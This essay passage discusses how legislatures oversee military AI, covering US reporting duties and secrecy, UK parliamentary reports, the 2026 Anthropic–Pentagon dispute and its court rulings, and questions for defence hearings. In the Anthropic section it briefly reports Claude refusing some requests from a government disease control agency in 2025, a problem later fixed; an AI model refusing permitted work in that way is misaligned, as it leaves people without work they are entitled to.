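Lawmakers who understand AI may still lack the information they need to supervise its military use. At a hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern was not limited to autonomous weapons. Any member of Congress can understand this argument without training in machine learning. But to find out whether it describes American targeting, members would need to know how long reviewers spend on each target and how many wrong targets those reviewers catch, and the Pentagon publishes neither figure.

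Congress has slowly increased what the Pentagon must report. The defence act for 2024 requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 added a yearly report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 added notice of waivers. These duties all concern the directive or the weapons it covers, so lawmakers learn very little from them about Maven, which only advises. The Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 would put requirements for human supervision into law, but it too is about weapons.

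The Pentagon must also report each year on civilian casualties, but Congress did not ask it to state whether AI helped choose the targets. Adding a line on this to the report would oblige commands to record when they use AI. Without such records, an officer asked whether AI was used may only be able to answer "we don't know", as Central Command did about its strikes in Iraq.

Secrecy limits what lawmakers can do with the information they get. Members of Congress can read secret test results without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and members have little time to read technical reports alone. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information that a company keeps private. The case was about food stamps, but the ruling applies equally to software suppliers. The government can use it to withhold documents from journalists and researchers,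 but not from Congress, whose committees can demand them.

However, a committee normally issues a subpoena only if its chair or a majority wants one. After the Minab strike, nearly half the Senate complained about cuts to civilian protection staff, but such complaints do not oblige the Pentagon to answer, and it has not published its inquiry. In this case, lawmakers knew what to ask but lacked the power to compel an answer.

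Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a detector confuses launchers with grain trailers would disguise its launchers as trailers. Lawmakers should probably see such error rates in closed session. An enemy seems less likely to benefit from learning how many strikes involved AI last year, or who decided not to re-check old targets.

Congress's audit office already examines the Pentagon's AI programmes, and it could give lawmakers some of the information they lack by also checking targeting decisions. If cleared inspectors drew 300 approved targets at random and found that 15 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 2.5 and 7.5 percent. Investigating each target properly would take months, but lawmakers would get an estimate that neither the supplier nor the command had chosen.

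Lawmakers also control the money. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Congress could fund more analysts as well as more software, and it could make funding for one conditional on progress with the other.

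### Britain's Parliament

British lawmakers have studied military AI in public more thoroughly than most legislatures, but have less power to act on what they learn. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 on AI in weapons and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee called for human control throughout a weapon's life, a working definition of autonomous weapons, and a ban on AI in nuclear command. It also argued that Parliament could not oversee military AI without enough information, and that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government replied within a few months and declined to adopt a definition.

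That reply had some value because ministers had to give their reasons in public, but the committee could not make them change the policy. The House of Commons Defence Committee published its own report on military AI in January 2025, and was mainly concerned that the ministry was too slow to build expertise and adopt the technology. A legislature with more influence might therefore use that influence to make a ministry move faster.

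The British Parliament's say over going to war rests on custom. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and the government gave up its plan to join the strikes. In April 2018 a later government bombed Syria without asking Parliament first. Ministers have a policy of not commenting on special forces operations. If special forces used AI to choose a target, members of Parliament would probably learn about it from journalists.

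### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the 2026 fight over who sets limits on military AI was mainly between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute up to February. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

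On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to provide Claude without limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

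The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect the president, who appoints the people in charge of the armed forces, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could set conditions, commanders might have to check several companies' terms during a war, and another company's terms might be much worse. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the government's disease control agency. However, that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

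Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and was describing what its product could not safely do. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack people on its own, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. A company may ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

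The courts have disagreed, partly because they considered different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the evidence did not support calling it a saboteur. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed systems and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

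On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but reject the wider punishment.

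On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

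Both sides relied on the technology's unpredictability. In May Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, while Anthropic used it to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If other models are equally unpredictable, as the government conceded, replacing Claude with another supplier's model does not remove the risk.

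Anthropic's restrictions would have protected people less than either side implied. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. Humans approved the Minab strike and prepared to board the Chinese ship, so neither case would have broken the rule on autonomous warfare. A supplier's restrictions also stop applying when the customer changes supplier.

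A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and lawmakers would have to defend that law to voters. Legislation is therefore the best answer both to the Pentagon's objection about companies and to Anthropic's worry that "lawful" permits too much. But someone would have to check that the Pentagon complied. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each request. Anthropic cannot see these records, but inspectors working for Congress could ask for them.

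### Questions for a defence ministry

A legislator with ten minutes at a hearing could use them on questions that a ministry can answer with a number, a date or a name:

1. **Before the last operation that relied on an AI-written report, who read the original source?** The Chinese ship report went round the military before anyone caught the chatbot's mistake.
2. **When did someone last confirm what each building on the target list is used for?** American records still listed the Minab school as a military site years after a wall had separated it from the base.
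3. **What happened to the last ten warnings about the target list, and who answered them?** A note about the school never reached the commanders, and senior officers overrode a broader warning about old intelligence.
4. **How long do reviewers spend on a target, and how many planted errors do they catch?** One Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.
5. **Which mistakes did testers find, and when did the crews hear about them?** Tests had revealed that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the warning did not reach the crews' training before 2003.
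6. **Who can raise the number of civilian deaths that officers may risk in a strike, and when did they last do so?** Israel's high command raised it within hours of the attack on October 7, 2023.
7. **Which strikes last year used AI, and at which step?** Central Command could not say whether AI had been involved in its 2024 strikes in Iraq.
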